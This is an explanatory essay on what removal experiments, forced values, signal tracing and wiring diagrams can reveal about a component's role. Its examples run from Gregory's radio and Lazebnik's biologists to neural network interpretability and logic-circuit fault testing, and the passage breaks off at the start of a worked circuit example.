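# Inferring what a component does from removal experiments and circuit connections

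## What it means to say what a part does

Removing a part and seeing what changes is one of the oldest ways to study how something works. Physiologists silence or destroy a region of an animal's brain, geneticists disable a gene, and researchers who study artificial neural networks (the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots) switch off some of a network's components while it runs. They all then compare the altered system's output with the intact system's. If a monkey can no longer tell faces apart after losing a patch of brain tissue, an observer will readily conclude that the patch was for recognising faces.

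The experiment shows a difference between two outputs, but that conclusion is about what one part of the system was doing before anyone touched it. Whether the difference justifies the conclusion depends on how the parts of the system fit together and on what someone means by saying what a part "does".

A component, or part, is any piece of a system that an investigator can single out and act on, such as a resistor, a transistor, a neuron or a connection between two neurons. Its role is what it contributes to the working of the system. A full statement of that role covers what the component takes in, what it does to that input and where the result goes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, similarly asks that a description cover what makes a component active or what follows once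 it is active, and preferably both. The review treats every such description as a hypothesis and criticizes researchers in the field for often presenting hypotheses as conclusions.

### Two senses of "function"

In 1958 the psychologist Richard Gregory used a lamp dimmer to distinguish two things people mean by a part's function. Anyone who turns the knob and sees the light fade can correctly call the object behind the knob "the thing that dims the lamp" without knowing anything about electricity. An engineer would call the same object a resistance and could explain the dimming with a theory of the circuit.

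Suppose a 12-volt battery feeds a lamp with a fixed resistance of 6 ohms, and the dimmer sits in line between them. With the dimmer at zero, the current is 12 divided by 6, or 2 amperes, and the lamp draws 24 watts. With the dimmer at 6 ohms, the total resistance doubles, so the current halves and the lamp's power falls to 6 watts. Both descriptions fit these results. If the dimmer is instead connected alongside the lamp, each with its own connection to the battery, the lamp goes back to 24 watts and turning the knob doesn't affect it, provided the battery can hold its 12 volts. The dimmer is still the same 6-ohm resistance, but only someone with the engineer's description could have predicted that it would no longer dim the lamp.

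Removal gives odd results even on something this simple. If you take the dimmer out and leave a gap in the wire, the lamp goes dark, as if the dimmer had been supplying the light. If you then join the two loose ends, the lamp burns at full power, as if the dimmer had been holding the light back. Gregory's better-known example, a radio that howls when someone removes a resistor, involves the same kind of mistake. Anyone who knows the lamp's circuit expects both of its outcomes and can easily reconcile them.

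Philosophers of science have tried to define the engineer's sense. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, separates what a part does by itself from what that activity contributes to a larger mechanism. Someone can know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks are for in an engine. His main example is the heart, which he describes as contracting, expelling blood, pumping blood around the circulatory system, and distributing oxygen and calories to the body. The heart can contract with nothing around it, but expelling blood requires blood, circulating it requires arteries and veins in the right arrangement, and distributing oxygen requires oxygen. In Craver's view, a complete account of a part's role includes both its activity and its place in the arrangement.

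Craver builds on a definition that the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975. Roughly, a part functions as an F in a system if it can do F there and its doing F helps explain something the whole system can do. A part's function is therefore relative to the ability someone wants to explain. In the standard example, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, the heart is a pump relative to circulation and a noise maker relative to the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope. Cummins accepted this consequence, though critics thought his definition counted too many things as functions. Stopping the heart ends both the circulation and the noise, so that result alone can't show which one is the heart's real job. The investigator first has to settle which ability is under study. After that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's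 *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) points out, whether the part plays the role in question is a matter of fact.

### Four kinds of evidence

Investigators can get at a part's role in several ways, and each gives them something different.

A removal experiment, called an ablation, lesion or knockout depending on the field, disables a component and records the change in output. It directly shows how the output differs with and without the component on the inputs tested. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say that removal establishes a component's "causal relevance", which they distinguish from its causal role because the same difference can fit several accounts of what the component does. In one of their examples, suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but when the region is permanently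 destroyed, the song recovers after an initial disruption. Sudden silencing also upsets the regions downstream, so the immediate damage to the song overstates the silenced region's own contribution.

Neural networks raise a similar problem. A researcher can switch off a component in a finished network or train a new network without it, and the results can be very different. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports a roughly tenfold difference in networks that rescale their signals using statistics pooled over the whole input sequence. Switching off a component shows how much the finished network relies on it, while retraining shows whether a network could have managed without it.

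Forcing a value means setting an internal point to a chosen value and letting everything after it run as usual, which shows how the output depends on that point. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this exactly as replacing the rule that normally determines a variable with a constant and leaving every other rule alone. Removal is the special case in which the constant stands for "off". In a neural network, the researcher must choose whether "off" means zero, an average, or a value from some other input.

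Forcing can show more than removal because the chosen value can carry information. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model completing the phrase "the capital of France is". A researcher copies an internal value from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into this run and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, the copied value carries information about which country is in question. Sharkey and colleagues note that swapping values between these runs cannot reveal which components make the answer a city, because both runs call for one.

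Signal tracing means reading the values at points inside a system while a known input passes through it, as an electrician does with a voltmeter. The readings show what is present at each point, but not whether anything further along uses it. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could read off the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised the object. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applies this distinction to single units in a network. A unit responds to its inputs and influences later units, but its activity reflects only the inputs.

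A wiring diagram records which components feed which others, and how strongly. It shows every route by which one part could affect another, but not which routes carry a signal on a given occasion. It is especially useful for ruling out roles, because a part cannot filter a signal that never reaches it. Craver lists being in the right place at the right time among the ordinary tests for whether something can fill a role.

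### Necessary and redundant parts

When a system's parts simply add up, the change in output after removing a part equals that part's contribution. Craver's example is a glass of gin, which he contrasts with the circulatory system. Pouring out any tenth of the gin reduces the volume by a tenth, however much it was stirred beforehand. When parts interact, the change in output can overstate or understate the removed part's contribution.

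A part is necessary for an output if the output fails without it. This can happen because the part produces the output, because it supplies something to the part that does, or because removing it breaks something else. For example, removing a house's main fuse stops the kettle, the television and the lights. The fuse is therefore necessary for boiling water, but boiling water is not its role.

In 1961, Ernest Nagel proposed that saying the heart's function is to pump blood just means that, in animals built like vertebrates, circulation requires a heart. If so, removing a part would be a nearly ideal test of its function. The usual objection, which Cummins shared, is that an artificial heart can also keep blood moving. A heart is therefore not strictly necessary for circulation, yet pumping blood is still what a heart does in a body that has one.

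The opposite failure can occur when parts are redundant, meaning that the output survives the loss of any one of them. If a man wears both a belt and braces, his trousers stay up when either is removed. An investigator who removed one item at a time would record two null results and might conclude that neither holds up trousers. Removing both at once would reveal their function, because the trousers would fall.

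Something similar happens in mice. When a mouse has to wait before making a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show activity during the wait that predicts the movement. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Li and colleagues briefly silenced this area on one side. This disrupted the activity pattern, but it quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the wait. Silencing both sides was needed to show that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

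The obvious remedy is to remove parts in pairs, triples and larger groups, but the number of experiments grows quickly. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

### What is inside a neural network

Several of the systems in which people have studied these problems most closely are artificial neural networks. A network carries out a long calculation in small steps, and the small steps are its units. A unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule passes the total on if it is positive and gives zero otherwise:

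activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and the result is the unit's activation. Most networks also add a constant to the total. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs are good. Developers design the training procedure, but nobody decides what any particular unit will be for.

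The weights are the network's wiring diagram, and the activations are its signals. Suppose a unit has weights 1 and −0.5. If its inputs are 2 and 3, the total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the activation is 0.5. If they are 2 and 5, the total is −0.5, and the activation is zero. The wiring is the same in both cases, but a researcher who removes the unit by setting its activation to zero may see a large effect in the first case and will see none in the second, because the activation was already zero.

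A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. For each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers that starts as a code for the token there. Every component then adds its output to this list, forming a running sum called the residual stream. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the list has 4,096 numbers and 32 layers add to it in turn.

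Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For each word, a head computes how much to draw from each earlier position and adds the resulting mixture to the running sum. Feed-forward layers consist of ordinary units like the one above and work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the running sum at the final position by another table of weights to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

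Because the components add their outputs, the final score for a word breaks up into a sum as well:

score = contribution of the starting code + contributions of all the heads + contributions of all the feed-forward layers

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how to split a model's score for a word into a sum of direct contributions from its components. The split is exact except for a rescaling step that most models apply just before the end. If an attention head's output adds 2 to the score for "Paris", one can read that off without removing anything. But later components take the running sum of earlier outputs as their input, so the head also affects the score indirectly by changing what those components do. Its direct contribution leaves out these indirect effects.

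The running sum also makes the wiring diagram harder to use. Nearly every component can in principle affect every later one, since they all share the same list of numbers. How strongly one affects another depends on how much the later component's weights respond to the pattern the earlier one added. Each attention head also computes which positions to draw from based on the text, so part of the wiring changes with the input.

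Even so, Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every internal quantity of a neural network exactly, which they cannot do with a brain or an economy. In one sense they already know every low-level causal fact about the network. They lack a description that a person can follow, because the weights and activations come without labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that neurons and attention heads, the obvious candidates for parts, often fail to match up with clear roles. Sharkey and colleagues review many findings of single units that respond to several kinds of thing at once. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists, for example, study organs, cells or molecules depending on the question. A researcher who switches off the fifth attention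 head in the ninth layer therefore knows exactly what changed inside the model and in its output, but may still be wrong to suppose that this head, taken by itself, has a single role.

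## A radio set: removal compared with how repairers find a fault

Engineers know what every part of a radio does, so a radio is a good system for testing the reasoning behind removal experiments. Gregory did this in *Models and the Localisation of Function in the Central Nervous System*, where he also describes his lamp dimmer. He presented the paper in 1958 at a meeting on the mechanisation of thought at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The proceedings, published in 1959, include the discussion that followed.

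### The howling set

A condenser in a working radio fails, and the set begins to howl. Condenser is the older name for a capacitor, a part that passes rapidly changing currents and blocks steady ones. Someone who reasons about the radio as neurologists often reasoned about brain injuries will call the condenser a "howl suppressor", because the howl began when it failed. Gregory thought this conclusion was wrong, and the circuit shows why.

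The howl can come from a feedback loop through the power supply, which a radio's amplifying stages often share. When the last stage draws a strong, varying current, the supply voltage wobbles a little, and the early stages amplify the wobble along with the broadcast. A condenser across the supply smooths out most of the wobble. Suppose the stages together multiply a signal by 1,000 and, with the condenser in place, 1/100,000 of the output leaks back to the input. Each trip round the loop then multiplies a disturbance by 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01, so it dies out. Without the condenser, perhaps 1/500 leaks back, and the multiplier becomes 1,000 × 1/500 = 2. If the returning signal is in step with the original, the disturbance doubles on each trip until the amplifier reaches its limit, and the loudspeaker howls.

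So the whole loop produces the howl. Removing any one of the amplifying stages from the howling set stops the noise, so by the same reasoning each stage would be a "howl producer". Other faults can also make a disturbance grow in the loop, which is why Gregory could later use a missing resistor as the example instead.

The label "howl suppressor" is somewhat informative, since a designer may well have fitted the condenser to keep the set stable. But like "the thing that dims the lamp", it leaves out what the condenser does. The condenser gives the varying part of the supply current a short path back. If it were connected between two stages, the same condenser would carry the music from one to the other.

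Gregory contrasted the radio with a piano. If a piano loses the hammer for middle C, only that note goes missing, so the loss shows what the hammer does. In a radio, nearly every part contributes to every sound. Gregory argued that a radio with a part missing is no longer the system the investigator wanted to understand. In a 2006 recorded interview, *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, he still held that removal leaves "simply a different system", in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed. He thought brain imaging had the same problem, since a region that becomes more active during a task is also one of many interacting parts.

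### What his listeners objected

Warren McCulloch, the American neurophysiologist who had co-written an early mathematical model of nerve cells as logic elements, supported Gregory, but others at the meeting did not.

Horace Barlow, a physiologist who studied vision, defended removal experiments by citing the placing reaction of cats. If someone holds a blindfolded cat so that the back of its paw brushes the edge of a table, the cat lifts the paw and sets it down on top. In the 1930s the physiologist Philip Bard had found that cats lose this reaction in the limbs on one side when they lose the sensory and motor part of the cortex on the other side, but keep it when they lose nearly all the rest of the cortex.

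This is much better evidence than a single howling radio. A far larger operation elsewhere leaves the reaction intact, so general damage from surgery can't explain the loss. Barlow's objection is right about location, because removal can show which part of the cortex a reaction depends on, but it doesn't establish what that part does. The patch might register the touch or choose the movement, or it might only keep the spinal cord excitable enough to carry out its own reflex.

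John Bates, another neurophysiologist, brought up the loudspeaker and also pointed out that parts can be coupled to different degrees. Removing the loudspeaker stops the sound, but removing the battery stops it just as completely, so the silence doesn't show which part makes the sound. People are confident that the loudspeaker does because they can hear where the sound comes from and feel the cone move, and neither observation involves removing anything.

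The point about degrees is harder to answer. Even in a piano, a hammer serves one note, while the soundboard, which all the strings shake, serves every note. How far Gregory's warning applies therefore depends on the system and the part, and an investigator can't assume that a brain region is more like a condenser than a hammer.

J. T. Allanson's objection depended on the phrase "tightly coupled", and the argument needs a test for tight coupling. One possible test is whether the effect of removing two parts together equals the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A piano that loses two hammers loses two notes, one for each. If removing either of two radio parts silences the set, removing both also just silences it, so the joint effect is much smaller than the sum. An experimenter can measure coupling this way, but only by removing parts together as well as separately.

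The objections do not justify the step from "the set howls without it" to "it suppresses howling", but they do show that removal can find places that matter, and brain science has continued to use it for that. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) gives the example of the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers inferred from this that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. The review describes this causal link between damage and deficit as the method's main strength. It also warns that a patient may have had other problems, such as unnoticed small strokes, before the damage under study.

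Surgeons can use the evidence without knowing what role any region plays. Before operating on a tumour or on epilepsy, they may stimulate a site on the cortex to disable it briefly, and spare the site if a symptom appears. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (2023) cautions that sparing one such site doesn't guarantee that the patient will avoid the symptom, since removing tissue elsewhere may also cause it. The paper also describes a mistake about Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe. After doctors learned that damage there causes trouble producing speech, some researchers assumed that anyone with the same trouble must have damage there. When a function depends on several regions, the symptom shows only that at least one of them is damaged, just as a radio's silence shows only that something in it has failed. According to *Beyond one-to-one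 mappings*, which criticises the habit of pairing each region with one function, researchers in 2026 still regard matching lesions to symptoms as a foundational method.

### How a repairer works

Radio repairers start with a set in which a part has already failed, and they have to work out which one. The US Bureau of Naval Personnel's training course *Electronics Technician 3* (1959), from the same year as Gregory's printed paper, teaches that a technician must know what each component does before he can know that it isn't working properly. In a removal study, the experimenter is supposed to learn what each component does from the results.

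The technician works from two drawings. A block diagram shows each stage as a box, with arrows for the signal's path. A schematic shows every component, its value and its connections. The equipment's documents also list the voltages, resistances and waveforms a working set should have at various points. A reading outside the permitted range means that some component isn't working properly.

That component may not be the one being measured. In one of the Bureau's examples, a technician finds a steady voltage across a resistor at the input of an audio amplifier. Someone without the schematic might replace the resistor. A technician with it can see that a capacitor connects this point to the previous stage, where the steady voltage is high, and that the capacitor should let only the varying signal through. The fault is probably a leak in the capacitor.

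Repairers also narrow the search by comparing what still works with what doesn't. On one naval receiver, both an output meter and a pair of headphones indicate the signal. If only one of them responds, the fault lies in the circuits of the other. When two functions of a sonar set fail together, the Bureau advises repairers to suspect a circuit that both use, and to check the other functions before trying to pin down the fault.

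To find a dead stage, the technician replaces the broadcast with a known signal from a generator. The technician either follows this signal from stage to stage with a meter or feeds it in at successive points, starting near the loudspeaker and working backwards. The test signal has to suit the stage, so here too the technician needs to know what each stage does. An audible tone works for the later stages but is useless at the front of the set, which is built for radio waves.

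An idealised radio set with eight stages in a row makes the two approaches easy to compare. The test signal is a radio wave of 1,000 kilohertz (a million cycles per second) whose strength rises and falls 400 times a second to carry a 400-hertz tone.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Loudspeaker if the stage is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Radio amplifier | Faint 1,000 kHz wave | Stronger 1,000 kHz wave | Silent |
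| 2. Mixer | 1,000 kHz wave | 455 kHz wave carrying the same tone | Silent |
| 3. First intermediate amplifier | 455 kHz wave | Stronger 455 kHz wave | Silent |
| 4. Second intermediate amplifier | 455 kHz wave | Still stronger 455 kHz wave | Silent |
| 5. Detector | 455 kHz wave | The 400 Hz tone by itself | Silent |
| 6. Audio amplifier | Weak tone | Stronger tone | Silent |
| 7. Driver | Tone | Tone strong enough to work the output stage | Silent |
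| 8. Output stage | Tone | Tone with enough power to move the loudspeaker | Silent |

Removing any one of the eight stages silences the set. Someone with only the last column knows that every stage is necessary, but can't tell the detector from an amplifier or put the stages in order. Removing several at once doesn't help, because all 255 combinations end in silence. The middle columns show the signal measured on either side of each stage in a working set. Together with the block diagram, they are enough to identify each stage's role.

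Now suppose that stage 6 has failed and the technician doesn't know which stage it is. The quickest way to find it is to keep halving the part of the chain that could contain the fault. *Half-Split Method of Troubleshooting*, a passage in a US Army technical manual, also uses a path of eight stages, with measuring points lettered A to I from the input of the first stage to the output of the last. The technician starts in the middle, at point E, between stages 4 and 5. The signal there is good, so the fault must be in stages 5 to 8. The next reading, at G, after stage 6, shows no signal, which leaves stages 5 and 6. The signal is good at F, between those two stages, so stage 6 has failed.

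Three readings are always enough to find the faulty stage among eight, since each reading halves the number of stages that could contain the fault. Checking one stage at a time from the front would take about 4.4 readings on average if every stage were equally likely to fail. With 1,024 stages, halving takes 10 readings, and checking from the front takes about 512 on average.

The method depends on a clean boundary between good readings and bad ones. If two stages in a series of eight are dead, the search ends at the earlier one, because no signal gets past it. The technician repairs that stage and finds the set still silent, so the last of the six steps in *Troubleshooting Techniques*, another section of the same manual, is to check the equipment again after the repair.

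A loop like the one behind the howl has no such boundary, because the disturbance travels around it and appears at every point. In such cases, Army training material on signal paths recommends disconnecting or altering the feedback and watching the output. So repairers do use removal, but on a connection they have already picked out from the diagram, and with a definite idea of what should change.

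A radio can have a fault even when no part is bad. According to the US Navy's *Test Methods & Practices*, a receiver can lose sensitivity because its successive circuits are out of alignment with one another, even though each works acceptably on its own. Swapping or removing parts would not isolate this fault. The technician has to measure the receiver's response and adjust the circuits to the values in the manual.

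The Navy also tested how much it helps technicians to have information about function. Smillie, Smith and colleagues, in *Enriched Hybrid Job Performance Aid Development* (1985), gave technicians faults to find in the relay circuits of a launcher. Some used the ordinary manuals, and others used a new aid that combined step-by-step decision trees with diagrams of how each function flowed through the components. The group with the new aid solved every problem in half the time the other group took to solve 75 per cent of them. Their scores on a test of understanding the system rose by 56 per cent, against 27 per cent for the others. Only 16 people took part, 13 of them instructors, and the speed can't be credited to the diagrams alone because the aid also included decision trees. The gain in understanding is better evidence that the diagrams helped, because a technician can follow a decision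 tree without understanding the system.

The repairer's method depends on knowledge that a physiologist doesn't have. The repairer knows the design and is looking for the part that has failed, while the physiologist is trying to discover the design. To half-split a brain, someone would already have to know what a good signal looks like halfway through. For a physiologist, the method is therefore more useful as a list of what to find out (which parts feed which, and what the signal should be at each point) than as a procedure to copy.

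### Lazebnik's radio

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made a similar case to his own profession in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. The field was producing about 10,000 papers a year, but its models kept failing. A colleague had told him that this happens in every field, and that eventually the more facts people learn, the less they understand. Lazebnik suspected a flaw in biologists' general approach, so he imagined them applying their methods to a problem with a known solution, how to fix the broken transistor radio his wife had brought from Russia.

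His biologists get funding for a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the hundred or so components into families by shape and colour. Then they remove components one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and study the ones that malfunction, a joke about how geneticists damage genes at random. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire connects the radio to a long extendable metal object, which is named the Most Important Component, or Mic. A graduate student elsewhere finds a graphite object that some radios need instead of Mic and calls it the Really Important Component, or Ric. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs.

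Lazebnik doesn't explain what the objects are, but anyone who knows radios will recognise two aerials for different wavebands and the switch that selects between them. Both camps have sound data, because Mic is necessary with the switch in one position and unnecessary with it in the other. Once the biologists know that the radio has two bands, they no longer need to ask which aerial matters more.

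The imaginary biologists catalogue every component, describe the connections and record what happens after each removal and combination of removals. Lazebnik then asks whether they can repair the radio, and sometimes they can. If a part that is red in working radios is black and smells of burnt paint in this one, a new red part will probably fix it. But his radio also has parts that need tuning, and a wrongly tuned part looks the same and has the same connections as a properly tuned one.

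The formula for a tuned circuit makes the difficulty concrete. A coil of inductance L and a capacitor of capacitance C respond most strongly at the frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

With a coil of 200 microhenries and a capacitor set to 127 picofarads, the circuit resonates at about 1,000 kilohertz. If the capacitance drifts to 100 picofarads, the resonant frequency rises to about 1,125 kilohertz, and the circuit no longer picks out a station at 1,000. A wiring diagram without component values would be the same in both cases, so a repairer couldn't use it to tell the working radio from the broken one.

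Lazebnik thought that an engineer, or even a trained repairman, would almost certainly fix the radio, and that they differed from biologists in the language they use. Biologists typically draw a favourite protein in the middle of a page with arrows to everything else, and describe it in phrases too vague to yield a clear prediction. Engineers draw circuits by fixed rules and include quantities, such as the capacitance of each capacitor. Any engineer can read such a drawing, recognise familiar modules like an amplifier in an unfamiliar device, and calculate what the device will do. Lazebnik wanted biology to develop such a formal, quantitative language and teach it to every student.

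In Lazebnik's satire, the biologists take radios apart, crush them and cut their connections, but nobody tunes a working set to a station and measures the signal as it passes through the circuit. Lazebnik comes close to this point when he asks whether biologists know what they would need to measure in a cell's signalling pathway. He thinks a formal description would show them, just as gaps between calculated and measured reaction rates once led biochemists to undiscovered enzymes.

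He expected his colleagues to object that cells are too complex for engineering methods. He answered that a method that struggles with a simple system is unlikely to do better with a complicated one. That is a good argument against relying on removal, but it doesn't show that circuit diagrams will succeed on cells. He also argued that things seem more complex the less people understand them, so the inside of a radio seems complex to most biologists but not to an engineer. He answered the objection that living things are fundamentally different from machines with the example of urea, which chemists once believed only a living body could make, until one of them made it from inorganic materials. In *The brain as an engineering problem* (1961), Gregory had been similarly impatient with Gestalt psychologists for appealing to the special nature of "organic unities", which he saw as in effect a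 warning against further inquiry.

*Commentary on "Can a biologist fix a radio?"* (2016), a post on a neuroscience blog, describes the problem Lazebnik saw as present in brain research too, where findings pile up without producing understanding. It agrees with Lazebnik's conclusions but rejects his argument from the radio.

In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* (2017), the plant biologist Sophien Kamoun replaced the radio with a smartphone and the biologists with visiting aliens. He argued that an organism's genome sequence is separate from its body, just as a smartphone's software is separate from its hardware. Biologists who can edit genomes can therefore reprogram living things without understanding them deeply, much as people write apps without knowing how the chip works. This may well be the faster route to a useful crop or a treatment, but it is less of an answer to Lazebnik's complaint.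 A person who edits a gene still has to know what the gene does, without the kind of documentation that app writers have, and an edit that works doesn't explain why it worked.

Lazebnik acknowledged that his metaphor might exaggerate the weakness of purely experimental methods. The radio experiment was imaginary, so nobody could check how badly the biologists would have done until two neuroscientists, inspired by his paper, tried their field's methods on a microprocessor.

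## A hidden logic circuit: what can be recovered in principle

Engineers build microprocessors out of logic gates, whose wires carry only two values, 0 and 1. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If a circuit is small enough, an investigator can list every possible design and cross off those that an experiment rules out. A part's role is identifiable if it is the same in every remaining design. Counting the remaining designs before and after a removal experiment shows exactly how much the experiment narrowed the possibilities.

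### Twenty-seven designs with the same results

Suppose a sealed box has two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 only when both are 1. Inside, two wires, p and q, feed an AND gate that produces the output. An investigator knows all this and wants to find out how p and q depend on a and b. The investigator can try all four combinations of inputs and remove either wire by setting it to 0.

Each wire is 0 or 1 for each of the four combinations of a and b, so it could follow any of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. That gives 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs of rules for p and q. Only 27 of these match the intact box's outputs. When a and b are both 1, the output is 1, so p and q must both be 1. For each of the other three combinations, the output is 0, so p and q can be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 pairs.

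Removal doesn't shorten the list any further. With p at 0, the AND gate outputs 0 whatever q is. The same happens when the investigator removes q, or both wires. All twelve readings (three removals, four input combinations) are 0, and they would have been 0 for any of the original 256 pairs. Here are three of the 27:

| a, b | Box output | p = a, q = b | p = a AND b, q = a OR b | p = a, q = (NOT a) OR b |
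|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | p 0, q 0 | p 0, q 0 | p 0, q 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | p 0, q 1 | p 0, q 1 | p 0, q 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | p 1, q 0 | p 0, q 1 | p 1, q 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | p 1, q 1 | p 1, q 1 | p 1, q 1 |

The wires play quite different roles in these designs. In the one on the left, each wire passes on one input. In the middle one, p already carries the final answer and q adds nothing, yet removing either wire stops the output. In the one on the right, q is 0 only when a is 1 and b is 0, so it works as a veto. An investigator could correctly report that p and q are both necessary in all three designs without knowing what either wire does.

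Setting p to 1 is far more useful than setting it to 0. An AND gate with one input at 1 outputs the other input, so the box now outputs q, and four readings show q in full. If they are 0, 1, 0, 1 in the table's order, q is a copy of b. Four candidates for p remain, because wherever q is 0, p could be either 0 or 1 without changing the intact box's output. Four more readings with q set to 1 show p as well, leaving only one possible pair of p and q.

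A probe on each wire would reveal p and q without interfering with the box. But if the investigator doesn't already know what the last gate is, the readings may not identify it. In the middle design, p is never 1 while q is 0, so the readings fit both an AND gate and a gate that copies p and ignores q. To tell these apart, the investigator has to force p to 1 and q to 0, a combination that never occurs in the box on its own.

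The wiring diagram can be enough to identify the circuit without any experiments on its internal components. Suppose it shows that p is connected only to a, and q only to b. Since p must be 1 when both inputs are 1, it is either a copy of a or permanently 1. Likewise, q is either a copy of b or permanently 1. The output is right only if both are copies, so one candidate remains. If q is instead connected to both inputs, five candidates remain.

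Removal fails on this box because it uses the value 0. If the last gate were an OR gate, setting p to 0 would instead make the output equal to q, and setting it to 1 would hide q. Whether 0 is informative depends on what the next part does with it, so an investigator who doesn't know the next part can't choose the value in advance.

### Faults that a chip tester can't tell apart

People who test newly made chips for defects have the same problem. They often model a defect as a single line that stays permanently at 0 or at 1, as described in TU Delft's course slides *Module 3 Fault Modeling*. A line stuck at 0 amounts to a removal. The slides call two faults equivalent if every test that detects one also detects the other.

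If an AND gate has inputs x and y and output z, then z is always 0 when any one of the three is stuck at 0. No combination of input values can therefore distinguish these three faults. The textbook *Logic Design for Array-Based Circuits* lists this equivalence and the corresponding one for an OR gate with an input or the output stuck at 1.

The gate's remaining faults are easy to tell apart. With x stuck at 1, the output is wrong only for the input 0, 1. With y stuck at 1, it is wrong only for 1, 0, and with z stuck at 1, it is wrong for every input except 1, 1. So the six faults fall into four distinguishable groups. In general, according to course notes from the University of New Mexico, a gate with n inputs has 2(n + 1) stuck faults, of which a tester needs to consider only n + 2.

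Testers benefit from this because they mainly want to reject bad chips. In *Lecture Slides for ATPG* (automatic test pattern generation), Kalla therefore recommends testing only one fault from each group. Finding the failed line is harder. According to the University of New Mexico notes, even a complete set of tests through a chip's outer connections can narrow a fault down only to its group, and testers generally don't run a complete set for large circuits.

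Someone who removes wires to learn their roles has the same problem as the person looking for the fault. Removing x, y or z gives the same result, so they can't tell from it whether the removed wire carried a value used to compute the answer or the answer itself. Removing several wires at once may not help either. *Logic Design for Array-Based Circuits* points out that some combinations of faults behave exactly like a single fault, and removing both p and q from the sealed box is one such combination.

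To detect a line stuck at one value, a tester picks inputs that would normally give it the opposite value. The tester must also set the rest of the circuit so that the difference reaches an output, where it can be seen. Computer scientists later built a general theory of learning hidden circuits on this second step.

### Inputs and output only

How much an investigator can recover depends on what they can set and observe. In the most restricted case, they can choose the inputs and read the final output but cannot observe or change anything inside the circuit.

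In the two-input box, a full table of inputs and outputs left 27 possible designs. For larger circuits, even collecting the full table is impractical. A circuit with 64 inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 500 years. The investigator has to generalise from a small sample, and there is good evidence that no method can do this efficiently for circuits in general. *Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2008) cites Kearns and Valiant's 1994 result that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can learn some classes of even fairly shallow circuits from examples. Later work extended this result to learners who choose the inputs themselves.

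A cipher is a circuit designed to be unpredictable to anyone without the key, however many examples of its output they have seen. A general method for learning circuits from inputs and outputs would therefore break ciphers.

### Forcing wires and watching one output

In 2006 Angluin, Aspnes, Chen and Wu asked how much it would help if the learner could also intervene inside the circuit. They had gene experiments in mind, where biologists suppress a gene or make it overactive and observe the effect on the organism. They published a fuller version of the work in a journal in 2009.

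The learner in their model has a list of the circuit's wires and knows which one is the output, but doesn't know how the wires connect or what any gate does. In each experiment the learner fixes any wires at any values, lets the others take whatever values follow, and sees only the output. The learner succeeds if it produces a circuit whose output matches the real circuit's in every such experiment. This is a stricter test than matching the intact circuit's output, since the experiments include every possible removal.

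Angluin and her colleagues showed that this kind of access is enough for circuits that are shallow and have few inputs per gate. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest route from any wire to the output. If the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of wires, and the inputs per gate stay below a fixed limit, the number of experiments grows only as a power of the number of wires. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary. They had no comparable result for access to inputs and outputs alone.

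### A test path, step by step

The main tool is the test path, a single route from a wire to the output along which the learner holds every other input fixed. An example circuit has eight wires. Four are the inputs a, b, c and d. The others follow these rules, which the learner doesn't know:

- w is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1
- u = w AND c
- v = NOT d
- z = u OR v, and z is the output

Suppose the learner knows only that no gate has more than two inputs. It is easiest to start at the output and work backwards.

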